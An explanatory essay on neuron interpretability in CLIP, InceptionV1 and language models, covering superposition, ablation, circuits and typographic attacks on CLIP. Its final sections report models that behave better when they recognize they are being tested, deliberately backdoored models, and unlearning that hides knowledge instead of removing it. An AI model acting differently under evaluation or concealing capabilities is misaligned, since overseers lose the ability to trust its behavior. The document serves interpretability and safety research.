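The main evidence for superposition in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The old interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads out that combination, and that to his knowledge no one has published a second circuit of this kind. The newer interpretation is that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be either dogs or cars, and that later layers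 distinguish the two.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

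This is strong evidence that much of the mess in InceptionV1 had an ordinary cause, but weaker evidence about models with more to represent. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons and the model has to tell apart 1,000 classes, so at full size it has little need to share neurons between unrelated things. The smaller versions are therefore the better test. The CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied has about 2,560 neurons, and the model has to represent whatever appears in 400 million captioned images.

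An even more drastic experiment, also in 高's article, cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One combined the work of ten earlier curve detectors for different angles. But curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, often several at once, and superposition works badly for features that occur together, as the triangle shows, so a network would have had little reason to use it there. Shrinking a late layer that has to recognize thousands of rare subjects would be a more demanding test.

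### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it starts to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He traces the idea to a subsection of the CLIP article. The Philadelphia neuron fits it well, as it would have started with the spelling "Phil" and extended from that spelling to a city, a country and a man's name.

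Superposition predicts that the concepts sharing a neuron are nearly arbitrary, as long as they rarely occur together. If recursive generalization is the explanation, a chain of related concepts should connect them, and the network should have learned the links in order. However, a determined person can find a chain between almost any two concepts, perhaps even between Christmas and "ass". Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata does, guards against this because the intermediate steps have to appear at the right time. Another safeguard would be to mix real pairs of concepts with shuffled ones and have people judge how related each pair is without knowing which are real.

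### Neurons in language models

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

He advises treating the 90 percent as a rough indication. The share depends on how weak an activation the audit includes, whether the threshold is set by percentile or relative to the neuron's maximum, and what counts as one concept. A Trump neuron, for instance, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. The tools can also mistakenly make a neuron's roles look unrelated. This happened with a Titanic neuron because the tool looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

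That figure and the 1.7 percent from 2023 are based on different standards, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't show that neurons have become cleaner. The 2023 project counted a neuron only if a written explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in its activations, a much stricter standard than having one main function.

Counting by poles also makes it easier for a layer to appear to have mostly single-feature responses. In the triangle example, three of the four poles respond to a single feature, and only the negative side of neuron 1 responds to two, even though the layer was built to be in superposition. A high share of single-feature poles is therefore compatible with superposition, though it does make the neurons more useful to a person trying to interpret them.

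Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. The team then traced which other parts of the network drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

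They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether a second model could use them:

- Given a description, it could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Its simulation of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating that neuron.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

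Random text is an easy contrast, much like the extreme images in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests of vision models. The simulation result is more impressive because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron, but it also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron means one thing.

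Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits using neurons.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about password cracking and for a question about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

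Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so a consistent output is less surprising than a consistent input would be. The 1 percent figure measures something different from what Goh and colleagues studied when they sorted CLIP's neurons by the images that activate them.

### The replies

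The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

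The technical paper and Anthropic's study have weakened Potts's objection since October. Hilton's still holds, because people can understand most of a model's neurons individually without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on that difficulty. The study took Goodfire's 2.9 percent rise in loss as a budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

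| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent also depends on which parts of the model are counted. Its paper excluded the part that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that part, it found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. None of this tests whether each neuron has one job, which the group plans to examine in a labeling study. But even with perfect labels, a person would have a very long list of neurons to read for every word.

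### What this leaves for CLIP

The new evidence about neurons concerns language models, apart from the work on InceptionV1 and similar image classifiers. No one appears to have re-audited the original CLIP neurons with the newer tools, so the best estimate of how many are polysemantic still comes from the 2021 sample of 50.

Re-examining the neurons could raise or lower that estimate. Cammarata attributes part of the apparent polysemanticity in InceptionV1 to weak visualization tools, and the CLIP team used tools of the same generation, so some of the neurons they called polysemantic may stand for a single concept. But the CLIP team judged neurons by the stimuli that activate them, and better coverage of weak and negative activations could reveal additional concepts in neurons that seemed to stand for only one.

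## Whether a label describes what the neuron does, and its use for alignment

A label such as "Spider-Man" summarizes the images that make a neuron fire. The neuron's effect on the model's output is a separate matter. In the simplified score that Goh and colleagues use for matching an image with a caption, each neuron makes its own contribution:

$$x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}=\sum_i x_i\,(W x_{\text{text}})_i$$

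Here *xᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i* on the image, and (*W x*_text)*ᵢ* is a weight that depends only on the caption. Their product is the neuron's contribution to the score. The neuron's dataset examples contain no information about this weight, which differs for each caption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP has to choose between the captions "Spider-Man" and "a firefighter" for some picture:

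| Neuron | Activation | Weight for "Spider-Man" | Weight for "a firefighter" | Contributions to the two scores | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.8 and −1.2 | 3.0 |

Neuron A fires five times as strongly as neuron C but has only a thirtieth of neuron C's effect on the choice. Neuron B adds a lot to both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher. If the strongest images for neuron A all showed Spider-Man, the label "Spider-Man neuron" would accurately describe what activates it but misrepresent how CLIP recognizes him.

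The formula is exact only if the activations are the same at every position in the grid. In a real picture, the final attention layer weights some positions more than others, so a neuron can fire strongly in a corner that gets little weight.

How strongly a given neuron fires can still matter. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. The table, however, compares different neurons rather than strong and weak activations of the same one.

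The caption weights in CLIP sometimes reveal a role that a neuron's label does not suggest. For example, a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 helps match images to "embarrassed". Other roles are easy to guess from the label, such as a neuron for question marks helping with "curious" and one for jail helping with "persecuted".

### The CLIP study's own tests

An experiment on a neuron can test for sufficiency, necessity or mediation. A neuron is sufficient if activating it is enough to change the output, and necessary if the model fails without it. It mediates an effect if the effect passes through it, as a drawing of Spider-Man might raise the score of his name by making unit 244 fire.

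The ImageNet classifier reaches 56.4 percent top-5 accuracy with about three neurons per class, compared with 0.5 percent for five random guesses among 1,000 classes, so a few neurons carry a lot of information. But Goh and colleagues fitted the classifier after CLIP was trained, so its accuracy doesn't show that CLIP itself uses this information. Nor does it show that these neurons are necessary, because other neurons may carry the same information.

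The emotion experiment tests CLIP itself, because raising one neuron's activation changed the score of the matching word. This is evidence that the neuron's activation is sufficient to change the score, but only for the last step before the output. The experiment doesn't show that the neuron is specific to one emotion, since a neuron that raised the scores of all emotion words would pass the same test. No one removed a neuron to see whether CLIP could still recognize the emotion in a real face.

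Typographic attacks are the study's most famous result. If the same neurons respond to objects and to written words, a written word might make CLIP detect an object that isn't there. The team printed text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering 7 to 8 percent of the pixels, and counted how often a classifier fitted to CLIP's features switched to the target class. They found some of the texts by searching for neurons sensitive to particular words, and others by trying short ImageNet class names by brute force.

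| Text added | Target class | How the team found it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Brute force | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Neurons | 36.4% |

The attacks found by brute force show that CLIP confuses words with things, but they are not evidence for any neuron's label. The attacks found through neurons are better evidence. For example, a search through class names would have missed "meow" because it is not the name of a class.

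Still, anyone who knew that CLIP can read might have thought of "trash" or "meow" without looking at a neuron. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and later proposed the attacks. A fair test would compare words chosen by looking at neurons with words that people guess unaided, and count the failures as well as the successes.

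The attacks also do not establish that the neuron mediates the word's effect on the classification. The word "trash" changes the activations of many neurons at once, and the waste-container neuron may play only a small part. To find out, researchers could add the word, hold that neuron at its value for the original photograph, and see whether the attack still works. Goh and colleagues do not report this experiment.

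On the checklist from *Zoom In*, the attacks add to the evidence from synthetic stimuli and the caption weights add to the evidence about how the neurons are used, but the other gaps remain.

### Why removing one neuron reveals little

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* why ablation can be a misleading test of whether a neuron is necessary. They studied a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a 12-layer transformer. The transformer divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector that becomes the output. In each layer, attention heads move information between these vectors, and then each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to each of them.

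They distinguish three effects that a neuron can have on the output:

- The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the output vector without passing through any later layer. In this model it is negligible.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the output when someone replaces the neuron's activation with its average. It is often small because many neurons encode the same concept, and because later layers can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.
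- The second-order effect is what reaches the output from the neuron through later attention heads.

For neuron *n* and image *I*, the second-order effect is

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,a_i^{h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{h}\,w_n\big)$$

where *pᵢ* is the neuron's activation on patch *i*, and *aᵢʰ* is how much attention head *h* gives that patch. The vector *wₙ* is what the neuron adds, and the matrices *Wʰ* and *P* carry it through the head to the output. The first bracket depends on the image and the second does not, much as activation and caption weight separate in the formula for the original CLIP.

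The team then ablated all the neurons in layer 9 together. The model still classified 52.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly when they replaced the neurons' activations with averages, but only 29.6 percent when they replaced just the second-order effects with averages.

Removing one route does more damage than removing everything because of when the removal happens. In the 52.3 percent case, the later layers receive the altered activations and can adjust to them. In the 29.6 percent case, the team subtracts the contributions after the later layers have run, so they can't compensate. The 29.6 percent figure therefore measures how much these neurons contribute while the network is intact, and the 52.3 percent figure measures how much the network depends on them. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the second-order effect as the better guide to a neuron's function, which seems right, but it does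 not measure necessity.

Language models have similar redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Each neuron in the transformer CLIP had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. For the other images, replacing the effect with its average reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing each neuron's effect with a multiple of a single direction for that neuron reduced accuracy hardly at all. That direction lies in the space where CLIP compares images with captions, so it can be described as a weighted sum of texts.

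Many of these descriptions mix concepts. The top words for neuron 2914 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the top phrases include a limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues give ships and cars as an example of unrelated concepts, but this neuron may be less arbitrary than it looks. Yachts, limousines and convertibles are all expensive, and Cirrus is also the name of a light aircraft maker, though the Bullmastiff's neck is harder to explain.

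Short labels lose information. The model came close to its original accuracy only with 128 texts describing each neuron.

They tested the descriptions with a more careful variant of the typographic attack. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they picked words that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong class. They had other AI models write descriptions of scenes that included those words and generate images from the descriptions, then counted how many of 100 images fooled CLIP.

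| Source of the words | Dog and deer | Average over five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant neurons, second-order effects | 22.7 | 9.7 |
| Relevant neurons, indirect effects | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Words most similar to the class difference | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most of the images fail, but the neurons do better than the alternatives, a comparison the 2021 attacks lacked. The method still does not account for how a neuron changes where later heads attend, or for how neurons affect one another.

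Only an attention layer follows the multimodal neurons of 2021, so no later neurons can compensate if someone removes unit 244. Ablation should therefore be more informative there than in the middle of a transformer. But other neurons in the same layer may also help CLIP recognize Spider-Man, so CLIP might still recognize him without unit 244 even if that neuron contributes a good deal in the intact model.

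### Testing groups of neurons

Testing a group of neurons together is one way around redundancy. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The team scored the strength of this preference, *m*, and looked for a small circuit *C* of neurons responsible for it.

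To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the neurons averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the preference, which is evidence of sufficiency. They then did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. If the preference disappears, the circuit is necessary too.

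About 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, came close to a perfect result on both tests. Earlier comparisons had favored sparse autoencoder features over neurons partly because the comparisons used the outputs of each neuron layer, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. Using the activations of the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

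Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the test doesn't require knowing what the individual neurons mean. The team also studied a question that takes two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by manipulating them. In this task, a label for a set of neurons predicts what an intervention will do.

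The same approach would suit unit 244. Researchers could look for the smallest group of neurons that keeps CLIP scoring "Spider-Man" above other captions, check that this stops when the group is removed, and measure how much unit 244 contributes.

### Unexpected associations and missing neurons

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Neurons are relevant because studying them may reveal something about a model that nobody thought to test.

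Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". One neuron could respond to such a mixture for superficial reasons, as the Philadelphia neuron does, so they checked whether the association held across the whole layer. They rendered words as images, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without that subtraction, nearly all words produce similar activations because they are all black text on a white background.

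"Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest observed for any word that did not contain "terror". This is a good use of a neuron, because it led to a hypothesis that was supported by a measurement that did not depend on that neuron alone. However, the measurement used pictures of words. To show that CLIP treats photographs of Muslims differently, someone would have to compare how those photographs and photographs of other people score against captions about terrorism.

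The caption weights come closer to showing what a neuron does. A neuron for LGBT symbols helps match an image to "accepted", one for overweight people helps match it to "confident", and one for Asian culture helps match it to "pressured". Goh and colleagues call neurons for sensitive topics a warning sign, but note that such neurons do not necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, a neuron for hate speech might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them.

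The absence of a neuron for a concept is much weaker evidence. CLIP recognizes San Francisco without a neuron for it, and a language model could likewise represent deception without a deception neuron, so an auditor who finds no such neuron has not ruled out deception.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help with practical safety work in language models. They chose neurons both by what activates each neuron and by what it adds to the output. At detecting harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. At steering a model's behavior, they did about as well as trained methods.

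They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately given flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The researchers could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the model before the extra training. This comparison is a big advantage, but it would not help find a flaw already present in the earlier model.

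Their study of "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, gives another reason not to assume that a model lacks knowledge it doesn't show. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can fail every question on a subject and still contain the answers.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Circuits researchers hoped to explain whole networks, neuron by neuron and weight by weight, so that people could look for dangerous mechanisms that no test had triggered. This goal is much more ambitious than giving auditors leads. Cammarata thinks the prospects for this kind of research may be far better than he had feared.

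Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved in the other direction a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, though they did not rule it out or say that others should stop trying. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought they had learned too little because they measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They now recommend choosing a concrete safety-related task, trying the simplest methods first, and judging an interpretability method by whether it does better than those.

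Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The researchers could do this without a complete account of the model or a neuron with only one meaning.

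One reader replied that choosing projects this way steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do such research but disagree among themselves about how much.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems that its activations would reveal.

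How accurate a neuron's label must be depends on what it is used for. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate many wrong labels, as long as investigating them reveals problems that other methods miss. Someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden goal needs correct labels for everything that could matter, including concepts spread over many neurons. The evidence from CLIP and from language models supports using labels to find leads much better than it supports using them for certification.
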